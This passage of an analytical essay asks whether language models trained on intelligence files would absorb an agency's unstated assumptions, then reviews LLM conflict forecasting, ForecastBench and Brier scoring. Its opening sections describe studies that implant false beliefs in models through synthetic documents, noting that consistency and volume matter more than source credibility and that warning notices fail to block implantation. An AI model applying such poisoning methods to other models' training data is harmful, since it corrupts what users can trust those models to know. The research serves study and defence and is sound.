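Looking inside a model may not reveal a conception either. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. Even probes designed to find any consistent difference missed all the false claims about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. They caught most of the less plausible falsehoods.

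Asking the model whether it held any surprising beliefs often exposed the implanted claim. This probably worked because the synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. An agency's reports would not describe its own conception as surprising, so the same question would probably not expose that conception in a model trained on them.

### Repetition counts for more than authority

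Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to find out what made the training work. They began with poor documents that contradicted the invented world in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. They then had a model improve one feature at a time. Belief in the claim grew substantially stronger when the documents were made consistent with each other or supported the claim directly, but making them look realistic had much less effect.

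The people and institutions cited for the claim had little effect on the belief, which was equally strong whether the documents named well-known experts, invented ones or nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Earlier experiments had suggested that models learn to give more weight to sources that look reliable, so the researchers had reason to expect credibility to matter more.

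If this holds for intelligence reports, a model trained on them might give little weight to whether a statement came from a proven agent or from a clerk repeating last month's summary. A conception would benefit most, because it appears in documents of every kind, many of which depend on one original judgement. In the experiments, belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. An office that wrote ten reports a day, all taking its conception for granted, would produce 2,000 in about seven months and 10,000 in under three years.

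With the total fixed at 40,000, documents generated from many different prompts were no better than paraphrases of one description at getting the model to state the claim, but much better at getting it to use the claim in indirect reasoning. An agency's files are similarly varied, because the same assumption about an adversary can appear in a daily summary, a budget request, a training manual and a briefing for a minister.

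In another experiment, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also listed which parts were untrue. Neither version did much to stop the model from adopting the plausible claims, although it easily identified the documents as false when asked about them. An agency that stamped an old assessment "superseded" and left it in the training set might therefore still teach the model the assessment. The comparison is imperfect because an agency correcting an assessment would also write new reports based on the corrected view, and the model would be trained on those too.

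### Beliefs that no document states

Documents about baking at 450°F state their claim openly and often. Intelligence reports usually leave the conception unstated and explain the day's events in a way that makes sense only if it is true. Vague support weakened the effect in the baking experiments, so unstated assumptions might have little influence.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, found that documents sharing an assumption can have a good deal of influence on a model trained on them. The study draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that a core belief about oneself shapes how a person reacts to events. The researchers trained ten open models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, on sets of short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set was written from one of six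 core beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

A questionnaire written by clinicians then described 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The test recorded the reply to which the model gave the highest probability. The trained belief's share of the choices rose to between 31% and 41%, depending on the model, on kinds of question that the training had not covered, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Training on reactions from which the belief was hard to infer had a somewhat smaller overall effect than training on reactions that made it nearly obvious, but about the same proportion of the effect carried over to other kinds of question.

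Two of the kinds of question the model wasn't trained on resemble an analyst's work. They concerned what a person notices and remembers, and how a person explains events. The trained belief gained 8 to 21 percentage points on attention and memory, and 10 to 24 on explanation. In terms of Bayes' rule, a model that has learned to explain setbacks in one way will tend to treat new setbacks as fitting that explanation, whatever caused them. An officer who writes "the troops are there for the exercise" is likewise recording a reaction, and may not state the belief about Egypt behind it.

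The training also changed behaviour on an unrelated task. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable answered "I don't know" to factual questions about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, even though they had known the answers. Wu and colleagues predicted this before testing.

The analogy is limited because the beliefs concern the self, not a foreign government, and because the largest shifts came when the model learned the reactions as its own replies in conversation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average shift was 22.0 points for the model's own replies, 16.5 when the same sentences appeared as another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they appeared as examples on a worksheet. Files of reports resemble the last two formats more than the first. Still, the weakest format produced about half the effect of the strongest, and the models' judgements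 about other people changed along with their judgements about themselves.

Unlike training on the other beliefs, training on the belief of being unlovable raised the choice of a different belief, "worthless", more than the choice of "unlovable" itself. The clinicians who checked the questionnaire had also often confused these two. A model trained on an agency's reports might pick up a neighbouring belief that the agency does not hold. For example, reports that Egypt would not fight without bombers might lead it to learn that Egypt would not fight at all.

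### Letting a model read the files instead

An agency can instead put the relevant files in the prompt without training the model on them, which is roughly what the Pentagon permitted before the new plan. The experiments suggest that using the prompt instead of training affects how firmly a model holds a conception more than whether it uses one.

Slocum and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that received the false claim in a persuasive prompt. Both applied the claim in practical tasks and indirect calculations, but when challenged, the prompted models often gave it up while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it. Wu and colleagues found that training a model on a belief still affected its questionnaire answers after they controlled for similarity of wording, while describing the belief in the prompt had almost no remaining effect.

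In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a claim in a prompt affect a model as strongly as training on that claim would. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims, each preceded by a special field stating the relevant claim. They then put a new claim in that field and measured how often the model acted on it without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the model did this 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

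The comparison used 25 separate models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim. In the push-back test, a user asked whether the model was sure and then told it that authoritative sources disagreed. The single-claim models continued to affirm their claims most often. The model trained to accept claims from its prompt did so less often, even after further training that rewarded it for not citing the prompt, and the original model with an ordinary prompt did so least often.

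This kind of push-back contains no new evidence, only a remark about authority, so yielding to it is not always good. A model that had correctly warned of war on 5 October 1973 would have faced the same pressure, because the most authoritative source in Israel disagreed. An agency needs a model that yields to evidence but not to rank, and the test does not separate a model's response to one from its response to the other.

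The original model also scored low because it almost always mentioned the source of a claim when it went along with one in the prompt. This is useful to an analyst, who can read "according to the assessment of 3 October, this is an exercise", look up the assessment and question it. Training removes the reference to a source, because the claim becomes part of what the model appears to know. Sutradhar and Roger also found that the single-claim models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist. That is a worrying side effect for a tool that handles unverified reports.

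Putting documents in the prompt also has practical advantages over training on them. An agency can quickly remove a discredited document from a prompt, but it cannot easily remove what a model learned from the document during training. It can also run the same request twice, once with past assessments in the prompt and once with only the raw reports, and compare the summaries. To make that comparison with a fine-tuned model, the agency would need to have kept a copy from before the training.

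A model can still adopt the conception, however, if it reads the documents in its prompt instead of being trained on them. If a search tool supplies forty documents and thirty-eight presuppose the conception, the model will probably interpret the day's reports to fit it, since prompted models readily used implanted claims. Those models gave up the claims only when somebody objected, and nobody objected to the conception at the meeting of 3 October 1973.

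### What mixture of documents would answer the question

In the baking experiment, all 40,000 synthetic documents agreed. Real files also include raw reports, dissents such as Merrick's memorandum, corrections, and sometimes documents like the Jericho Wall plan that contradict the conception outright. The main question for an agency is how much of this material the training data must include to keep a model from interpreting evidence only in ways that fit the conception.

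Existing results suggest that adding unrelated text does little to stop a belief from forming. Half of the training text in the baking experiment was ordinary web pages, and the belief formed anyway. Contradictory text seems to do more, since mixing in replies written from a second belief weakened the effect in the study of first-person reactions. Krestnikov's small models mostly preferred a false rule once it made up four-fifths of their training text. If agency files had a similar effect, a handful of dissents among thousands of assessments would change little. But those models had no earlier knowledge, and a large model that already has knowledge of wars and exercises may learn more from a single well-argued memorandum.

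A direct test would use invented countries, so that the model could not know the outcome. The researchers would fix the facts of this world themselves. Suppose they decide that bridging equipment appears at the border before 80% of attacks and in 20% of comparable periods without one, which makes the correct likelihood ratio 4. They would then generate several sets of files from the same events and train a copy of the model on each:

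- raw reports alone
- raw reports with assessments that explain every build-up as an exercise
- the same files with 1%, 5% or 20% of the assessments replaced by dissents
- the same files with later corrections added
- the same files with repeated versions of each assessment removed

Removing the repeats would raise the share of dissent without adding new text. The researchers should also compare blunt dissents with hedged ones, given how much direct support mattered in the baking experiment.

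Each model would then estimate the chance of an attack before and after reading a new report, and the researchers would calculate the ratio it had applied:

implied likelihood ratio = odds after the report ÷ odds before it

A model that moved from 5% to 17% would have used a likelihood ratio of about 4, which is correct in this world. One that moved from 5% to 5.5% would have used about 1.1, giving the equipment almost no weight as evidence. The test cases would have to include plenty of real exercises, because otherwise a model that treated every truck as a sign of invasion would score best. Giving the untrained model the same files in its prompt would show how much of any distortion comes from training and how much from the documents themselves.

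These results may also not apply to the models agencies now use, which are much more capable than the ones studied. But the available evidence gives no reason to expect larger models to be less affected by this kind of training. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of their claims in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the claims were at least as firmly established in the larger models as in the smaller ones.

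The Pentagon intends to start with unclassified data, which would leave time for such a test before any model is trained on assessments. The declassified American files from 1973 can't replace invented ones, because any current model has already been trained on later accounts of what happened. This rules them out even though they contain raw reports, a joint estimate and a dissent in realistic proportions.

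## Scored forecasts of conflicts and other events

The baking experiments showed that training can implant a belief that a model will then use, but they can't show whether ordinary training has already given a model something like the concept. One way to check is to have models forecast real conflicts and compare the forecasts with what happened. A model with the concept would forecast calm in the places that writers consider calm, and would keep doing so as the warning signs built up.

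### GPT-4o and 22 conflict zones

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B whether deaths in armed conflict would exceed 130% of their recent level in a given 30-day period. The questions covered 22 countries, from Myanmar to Poland. Nemkova took the correct answers from ACLED, a database of violent events around the world. The test used the latest 30 months for each country, which gave 660 cases, and 132 of them were escalations by this measure. In the main test, the models received only the country's name and the dates.

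Nemkova also measured how much English-language news each violent event attracted. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9. In the four most heavily covered countries (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases. Five of those cases were escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel in October 2023, when Hamas attacked.

GPT-4o's answer of "no" was right in the other 115 cases, so its accuracy was 96%. Nemkova compared it with a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula fitted to past data. The regression's inputs were eleven measurements of the previous 30 days, such as the number of deaths and whether violence was rising, and did not include the country. It flagged all five escalations but also raised 17 false alarms, so its accuracy was 86%. The counts below follow from the rates that Nemkova reports for the four countries.

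| Forecaster | "Yes" answers | Escalations caught (of 5) | Correct answers (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, country name only | 0 | 0 | 115 |
| Llama, country name only | 35 | 2 | 84 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 27 | 3 | 94 |
| "Yes" if deaths rose by over 30% in the last two weeks | 21 | 3 | 100 |
| Regression | 22 | 5 | 103 |
| Always "yes" | 120 | 5 | 5 |

GPT-4o has the highest accuracy and "always yes" has the lowest, but each gives the same answer in every case, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it provides no information about a particular month. A "yes" from the regression had a likelihood ratio of almost 7, because the regression predicted escalation in all five cases where it occurred and in 17 of the 115 others. Llama predicted the escalation of October 2023, but only because it predicted escalation in Israel in all 30 months.

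In a second test, Nemkova added the number of violent events in each of three earlier months to the prompt. In the heavily covered countries, GPT-4o's recall, the share of escalations it caught, rose from 0 to 0.6. It caught three of Iran's four escalations but still missed Israel's, so the added information changed its "no" predictions at least for Iran. In the other countries, GPT-4o caught fewer escalations when given the counts. Its total across all 22 countries fell from 68 without the counts to 24 with them.

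Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types and do not follow events. Several of GPT-4o's answers fit that description well. It predicted escalation in every month for Burkina Faso, Haiti, Mali, Myanmar and Sudan, and in no month for Israel. This resembles the concept, since a general view of each country replaced a judgement about the particular month.

### Weaknesses of the conflict-zone study

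The yes-or-no format makes the result hard to interpret. A forecaster would answer "no" whether they thought the chance of escalation was 10% or 0.1%. Escalations occurred in only 4% of the heavily covered cases. A sensible forecaster who knew only the country's name would probably also have answered "no" 120 times.

The regression had a lower threshold for predicting escalation. Nemkova fitted it so that the rare escalations counted for as much in total as the many quiet months. In effect, it predicted escalation whenever the probability exceeded about 18%, the share of escalations in the data used to fit it. GPT-4o's threshold was presumably 50%.

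GPT-4o and the regression also had very different information, since GPT-4o was given only a name while the regression used eleven measurements. The second test narrowed this gap by giving GPT-4o counts of events, but the question was about deaths, and the counts stopped before the last 30 days, which the regression did use. For October 2023, the counts would have ended in about August, and no count of violence up to then could have revealed what Hamas was planning.

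The regression had no information about Hamas's plans either, and its success in that month may have been luck. It raised alarms in 22 of 120 cases, so an alarm would fall on any particular case 18% of the time by chance. Random alarms would cover all five escalations only about once in 7,000 tries, so the regression had found a real pattern, but mostly one about Iran.

Five escalations are also too few to measure recall. A forecaster who normally catches 40% of escalations would miss five in a row about 8% of the time. The 120 identical answers are stronger evidence than the five misses. It is less clear that heavy news coverage caused them, because GPT-4o also missed all 30 escalations in Colombia, Ethiopia, Lebanon and Syria, which had moderate coverage.

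Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. GPT-4o's training text ended in about October 2023, so it may have included the first reports of the Hamas attack. Nemkova did not separate the cases before each model's cutoff from those after it, so the study doesn't show how GPT-4o would have judged the danger in September 2023.

### Five newer models and the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, after the training of several leading models had ended. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five of these models on the war, since they could not have learned about it in training. They chose 11 time points between 27 February and 6 March and gave every model the news published up to each one, which grew from 158 articles to 1,787. They asked 42 questions whose answers would soon be known, such as whether Iran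 would retaliate, and repeated five open questions at every time point.

The first time point was the eve of the attack. Each answer's score measures how close its probability was to the outcome, so readers can calculate the probability from the score.

| Model | United States strikes Iran | United States puts sanctions or diplomacy first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% |
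| Qwen3.5 | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 65% |

None of the models avoided predicting war, but each model's two estimates add up to well over 100%. That is possible because the questions had no deadline, and a government can try diplomacy first and bomb later. Even so, the interpretation of the same deployment changed with the question. When asked about sanctions and diplomacy, GPT-5.4 wrote that President Trump "appears to want leverage, not necessarily war for its own sake".

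When asked an open question before the strikes about how the crisis would end, all five models predicted a fairly quick end and described the military build-up mainly as pressure for a deal. An analyst who had asked only that question would have received a reassuring answer from a model that put the chance of strikes at 75% or more. Aman applied a single explanation of the 1973 build-up to everything, whereas these models produced two explanations, and the wording of the question helped determine which one appeared.

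In predicting war, the models agreed with much of what they had just read. The articles in the prompt quoted a source who had put the chance of military action at 90% nine days earlier, and another question on the eve of the attack mentioned an American operation by name. The study therefore can't show what a model would do when the consensus is reassuring, as it was in October 1973 and October 2023.

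The models' handling of precedent is more encouraging. The articles described a 12-day war in June 2025 in which the fighting had stayed limited and Iran had held back. But after the first strikes of 28 February, the models' estimates of the chance of a broader campaign were between 65% and 85%. Claude's output included the argument that Iran had survived one American attack and therefore feared total war less. In 1973, Aman's officers had similar reasons to doubt that the next exercise would resemble the last one, but did not act on them.

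However, some later news seems to have leaked into the prompts, possibly because news sites often update a page and keep its original date. Li and colleagues print Claude's full answer to a question dated 28 February, and it mentions that Mojtaba Khamenei had become Iran's supreme leader, which their timeline places on 3 March. Each model also answered each question only once, so a second run might have given somewhat different numbers.

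### How the early expectation of a short war held up

Li and colleagues report that the models first predicted rapid containment, then stopped predicting it as the war spread. In the first phase, up to Iran's retaliation on 28 February, GPT-5.4 predicted that the fighting would ease within one to four weeks, and Gemini predicted a decisive period of two to four weeks. Qwen and Kimi estimated two to six weeks, and Claude two to eight. By 6 March, most estimates were four to eight weeks for a lull and months or years for a lasting settlement.

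Pakistan brokered a truce on 8 April, five and a half weeks after the first strikes. According to ACAPS's *Four scenarios for the US Israel Iran regional conflict* (2026), the truce continued until the two sides signed a memorandum calling for a permanent end to hostilities. The shortest early estimates were too optimistic, but the ranges from Claude, Qwen and Kimi included the right answer from the start. Crisis Group's *A Sprawling Middle East War Explodes* counted more than a dozen countries that were fighting or caught up in the war. On 28 February, the models had given at least a 65% chance of other countries in the region becoming directly involved.

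The models' estimates did change, which is a good sign because Aman's did not. But reports of missiles landing in several countries are much stronger evidence than reports of troops at a border, so this test was easier than the one Aman failed. The models also overestimated some risks. After the damage to Iran's nuclear site at Natanz, Gemini put the chance that Iran would abandon its non-proliferation commitments at 95%, but by mid-March Iran had not done so.

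The five models scored 0.72 on average, where 1 is perfect and a forecaster who always answered 50% would get 0.5. This average should be read with some caution because the scoring rule, one minus the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, rewards exaggeration. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one who says 100% can expect 0.70.

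### How the Brier score works

The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% raises the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% raises it to 0.25. The same holds for any other chance, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe rather than exaggerating or hedging.

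Nemkova's 120 heavily covered cases illustrate the effect of rare events on the score. GPT-4o gave no probabilities for these cases, so the forecasts below are invented, but the outcomes and the regression's 22 alarms are real.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% in every case | 0.042 |
| 4% in every case (the base rate) | 0.040 |
| 23% in the 22 cases with an alarm, 0% in the rest | 0.032 |
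| 50% in the 22 cases with an alarm, 0% in the rest | 0.046 |
| 100% in the 22 cases with an alarm, 0% in the rest | 0.142 |

A forecaster who gives every event a 0% chance gets a Brier score of 0.042, which looks excellent beside the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The alarms do contain useful information, but the best use of them, forecasting a 23% chance of escalation after each one, improves the score by only 0.01. That figure is the share of alarms that proved right, which nobody would have known beforehand. Forecasting 50% after each alarm gives a worse score than ignoring the alarms. A Brier score therefore means little without another forecaster's score on the same questions.

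### The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters

The best-known comparison of this kind is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It collects probabilities for events that have not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training, as Epoch AI points out. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the rest from data series such as share prices or ACLED's event counts. The benchmark includes superforecasters, people with a record of ranking among the most accurate forecasters in tournaments.

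In October 2025, superforecasters still beat every model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Their Brier score was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (*AI forecasting in 2026*). A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that a system built for forecasting had matched the superforecasters.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one observed 41% of the time. For systems from xAI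 and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results don't prove equality, since a real difference could be too small to detect. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, which no AI had done before.

The main caveat is that the human forecasts are old. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered other questions since. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty and acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the humans worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although trials have shown that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters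 for the fall of 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

On Metaculus, professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. The lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

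Near-parity therefore seems real, at least for short-term questions. But most of those questions have little to do with surprise attacks. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, typical questions in the spring round were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

### How much forecasters add to the price they are shown

ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price with each market question. The price can be read as a probability, so if a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens costs 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. The market price is the closest thing in these tests to an organization's consensus, and forecasters can do well by just repeating it.

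*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compares 527 entries with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse. None did reliably better after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, because a few of 527 entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The case for a real advantage is also strongest for them, because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

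The Institute runs its own plain models, without search tools, both with and without the price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than that baseline. With the price, they scored 68.1, slightly less than the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting that consensus estimate unchanged.

A forecaster can score poorly and still know something the market doesn't. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, tested for such knowledge by predicting outcomes first from the price alone and then from the price and the forecast together. The improvement measures what the forecast adds. Across 25 rounds and about 371,000 forecasts, adding a model's forecast raised the probability assigned to what happened by around 0.1% on average. This gain did not rise between the models of 2023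 and those of 2026. For superforecasters the gain was about 9%, though that figure comes from a single round in July 2024.

Vaticinus develops its own forecasting systems. Its result mostly concerns models given little more than a prompt, while the leaders of July 2026 are elaborate systems that search for evidence. Systems from outside teams added slightly more than plain models, but their lead almost disappears when their best round is excluded. Both findings can be right, because a system may match the humans' score while staying close to the price.

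In a Financial Times test described by Good Judgment, an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its written reasoning, it relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the AI system's forecast wavered below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one decision is not much evidence that they can generally tell where a market is wrong.

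### When a weaker forecaster improves a stronger one

A model can improve a consensus forecast even when its own forecasts are less accurate. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four open models on 4,974 questions. The models answered without searching for news or seeing the outside forecast, which came from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the outside forecasts, but combining the models' forecasts with the outside ones improved on the outside forecasts' score by 3.35%.

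With one model, the combination works like this:

combined forecast = outside forecast + λ × (model's forecast − outside forecast)

If a market says 20%, the model says 50% and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 26%. A positive λ helps when the model tends to differ from the market in the direction of the truth, even if it usually goes too far. Tiwari and colleagues estimated the weights from earlier questions whose answers were known. A final check on 1,173 later questions found a similar gain, but the uncertainty range included no gain.

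The models' forecasts had more weight where fewer people had contributed to the outside forecast. Their combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. When the models had the outside forecast before giving their own, the benefit of combining the two fell by about half.

Both findings are relevant to intelligence agencies. An official estimate that depends on a handful of analysts, as Aman's did in 1973, is more like a thin market than a busy one. If the pattern carries over, a model's independent opinion would be more useful to the agency than to a large prediction market. The agency would have to ask for that opinion before showing the model the official estimate, because a model that had read Aman's "low probability" and behaved like most ForecastBench entries would have given a similarly low number.

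### Why a good average can hide missed surprises

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 60 of them concern crises in which the consensus puts the chance of war at 3%. Ten of these crises end in war. One forecaster copies the consensus on every question and misses all ten wars. Another does the same, except that she gives each of the ten wars a 40% chance. That would take remarkable foresight, but it would improve her average Brier score by less than 0.006. In Dominus's analysis, the uncertainty about Cassi's advantage over the market spans about 0.035, so the two forecasters would be hard to tell apart on the leaderboard.

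Departing from a confident consensus also makes forecasts less accurate on average. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Dominus found that entries did worst relative to the market when the price was near either extreme and best when it was near the middle. Developers who tune a system for such a test therefore have good reason to make it follow the market when the price is extreme. That policy is right for most questions, but it would have been disastrous on 5 October 1973, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel.

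The Brier score also doesn't account for how a forecast will be used. Suppose being unprepared for a war is fifty times as bad as calling up the reserves for nothing. A government should then mobilize whenever the chance of war exceeds about 2%, so it should mobilize at a forecast of 3% but not at 1%. On a day when war does not come, the Brier scores of these two forecasts differ by only 0.0008. When war does come, the scores are still close, at 0.98 for the 1% forecast and 0.94 for the 3% forecast. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining separates the two better, at 4.6 and 3.5, but only in the rare cases when war comes.

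A tournament can score a minority hypothesis only if an organizer has thought to ask about it. To score the hypothesis of a limited Egyptian war, for example, an organizer would have to write a question like "Will Egypt cross the canal and stop?"

### A test on confident consensus

Researchers testing whether a model does better than the consensus should choose cases by how confident the consensus was beforehand, and include those in which the consensus turned out to be right. If they used only cases where the consensus was wrong, a model that contradicted every consensus would get a perfect result.

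ForecastBench already has material for a first attempt. About 3,000 of its market questions have known answers, and for roughly half of them the market price was close to 0% or 100%. If those prices were on average two percentage points from 0% or 100%, and were right on average, then about 30 of these 1,500 questions had the outcome the market considered unlikely. Researchers could check whether systems that had not seen the price gave those 30 outcomes a higher probability than the market did, and how often they raised false alarms on the rest.

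Suppose a system raised an alarm whenever it put the unexpected outcome above 15%, and did so in 12 of the 30 surprises and 60 of the other 1,470 cases. It would have missed 18 surprises, and 60 of its 72 alarms would have been false. But alarms would have been nearly 10 times as frequent among surprises as among other cases, so an alarm would raise the chance of a surprise from 2% to about 17%. Such alarms would be very useful to an agency watching a hostile army. If the system raised alarms at the same rate in both groups, its disagreement with the market would not help predict surprises.

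Few of these questions concern war, so a version for intelligence work would need real crises. Researchers could copy the design of the Iran study, giving the model dated news step by step and recording how much each report changes its estimate. They would need many crises that ended without war as well as some that led to it. Asking separately about an attack and a peaceful outcome in each crisis would also help, because the answers on the eve of the Iran war were so inconsistent. Researchers would have to collect the forecasts while the crises are still unresolved to avoid hindsight contamination.

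## Experiments on drawing out base rates and minority hypotheses

A model can learn a minority hypothesis in training and still leave it out of its answers. An analyst can try to draw it out by asking differently, which takes far less work than retraining the model. It seems natural to ask how often situations like this one have ended in war, and what else could explain these reports.

Most mobilizations do not end in war, so a base rate will often support a reassuring conception, while a minority hypothesis challenges it. An analyst in October 1973 who asked only for a base rate might have become more confident that Egypt was holding an exercise. If the analyst had asked only for alternatives, "war" would have been on the list during every exercise, with no indication of how likely it was.

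### Reference classes for October 1973

Giving a base rate requires first choosing a reference class. The obvious choice for Aman was Egypt's own record. The war scare of late 1971 and the alarm of April 1973 both passed without an attack, so the count was zero wars in two alarms.

A wider class consists of cases in which rivals massed their armies along a disputed line. India and Pakistan did this in 1951 and 1971, and Egypt moved its army into Sinai, towards Israel, in February 1960 and May 1967. War followed in 1967 and 1971 but not in 1951 or 1960. These are well-known crises, and a complete list would probably contain a smaller share of wars, because people forget build-ups that didn't lead to war.

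An analyst could also ignore the alarms and calculate how often the two countries had fought. Egypt and Israel had gone to war in 1948, 1956 and 1967, or three times in about 300 months.

| Reference class | Cases | Wars | Plain frequency | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian war alarms, 1971 to mid-1973 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| Rivals massing troops (four known crises) | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
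| Months since May 1948 | about 300 | 3 | 1% | 1.3% |

Suppose again that a government should mobilize when the chance of war exceeds about 2%. It would leave the reservists at home if it used the monthly rate, but call them up if it used the rate from the four crises. The two Egyptian alarms could support either decision. Neither led to war, so the observed rate is 0%, but Laplace's rule adds one case of each outcome and gives 25%. Two cases are too few to justify much confidence in either estimate. Even after twenty false alarms, Laplace's rule would put the chance of war above the threshold.

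Which cases count also depends on the exact question. Israel fired first in 1967, so that case counts if the question is whether war will break out, but not if it is whether Egypt will attack. Troops on the border define the class of four crises, so an analyst who starts from that class's 50% rate and then applies a likelihood ratio for the troops counts them twice. An analyst who starts from the monthly rate can apply the ratio, because that rate doesn't already account for the troops. A base rate from a model is therefore of little use without a list of the cases behind it.

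### Whether prompts make models use base rates

Base-rate neglect means judging how probable something is by how well the details fit, while ignoring how common it is. Some tests labeled as measuring it in language models measure a different error. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tests for base-rate neglect with a question that describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more probably a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Choosing it is an error about combining statements, which someone could avoid without using any base rate. The question is also so famous that a model may remember the answer.

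*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on pairs of scenarios, one with a feature that tends to mislead people and one without. The judgement scenarios covered base rates, irrelevant starting numbers, sunk costs and a preference for the status quo. The misleading features moved the models' answers by about 3 to 8 percentage points on average. Instructions meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy on the judgement scenarios by 4.4%, although they helped with other biases, such as favouring whichever option comes first.

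The result does not isolate base rates. The wording of such instructions can also be a problem. In a later experiment, Huang and colleagues told the model, as a corrective, that similar earlier situations "do not reliably predict future performance". A model that followed this advice would ignore base rates altogether. Warning an analyst's model against relying on precedent could have the same effect.

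*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of forecasting prompts, though it is older. It tested 37 additions to a plain request for a probability. Four models from 2024 answered 100 questions with each version. One addition told the model to give the historical frequency of similar events and adjust from there. Another told it to estimate in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.

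| Prompt | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Out of 100 similar cases | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 |
| Several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 |

The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so the gains from the base-rate prompts were modest. After a correction for the number of prompts tested, the gains were not statistically significant in the main analysis, although they were in a simpler one. In a second study, a prompt that combined both requests improved the score by only 0.004. Asking for several reference classes made no detectable difference, although it seems like the right remedy for the problem of October 1973.

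The effects of the two harmful prompts were clearly distinguishable from chance. So was the effect of a prompt in the second study that superforecasters had written, which worsened scores by 0.023. It asked the model for the odds of the event, then for two or three related statements, new odds if each statement were true, and a final estimate. This result is discouraging because the procedure is close to what an analyst would want a model to do. The Bayesian prompt also moved forecasts further from 50%, by an average of 20 points compared with 13 for the plain request. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, since a request to reason step by step moved them 17 points without worsening scores.

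These models are two years old, and newer ones reason at length without being told to. The prompts also left the model to recall the base rate by itself, and a model that recalls the wrong one gains nothing from starting with it.

In a September 2026 test reported in *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), a small model with 7 billion parameters searched the news and forecast 500 events, of which 15% happened. Its Brier score was 0.250, the same as answering 50% every time. A prompt stressing base rates, combined with a stricter selection of articles, improved the score to 0.184. That was still worse than the 0.159 the model scored with no articles, and the 0.127 that always answering 15% would have scored.

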